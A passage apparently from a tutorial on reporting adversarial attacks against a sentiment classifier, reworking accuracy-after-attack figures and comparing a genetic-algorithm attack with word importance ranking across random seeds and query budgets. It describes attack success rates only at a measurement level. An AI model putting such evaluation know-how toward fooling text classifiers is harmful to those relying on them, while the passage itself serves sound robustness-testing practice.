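| Only texts that kept their label | about 96 of 180 | 53% | 84,000 | 875 |

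A reader can get from the first row to the last without rerunning the experiment. The classifier's accuracy after the attack also changes, from the 18% the headline implies to 30% when the dropped reviews are counted and 42% when the texts whose sentiment changed are left out. The last figure is the least certain because it relies on a sample of 50, which has a margin of error of about 11 points.

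Suppose the tester repeats the attack with five random seeds and gets 106, 110, 113, 116 and 120 successes. The headline figure came from the best run, and the average is 113. Word importance ranking, with the same substitutes and the same query cap, succeeds on 108 of the 180 reviews and uses 54,000 queries, or 500 per success. On average, the genetic algorithm succeeds on five more reviews, but even its best run used 40% more queries per success.
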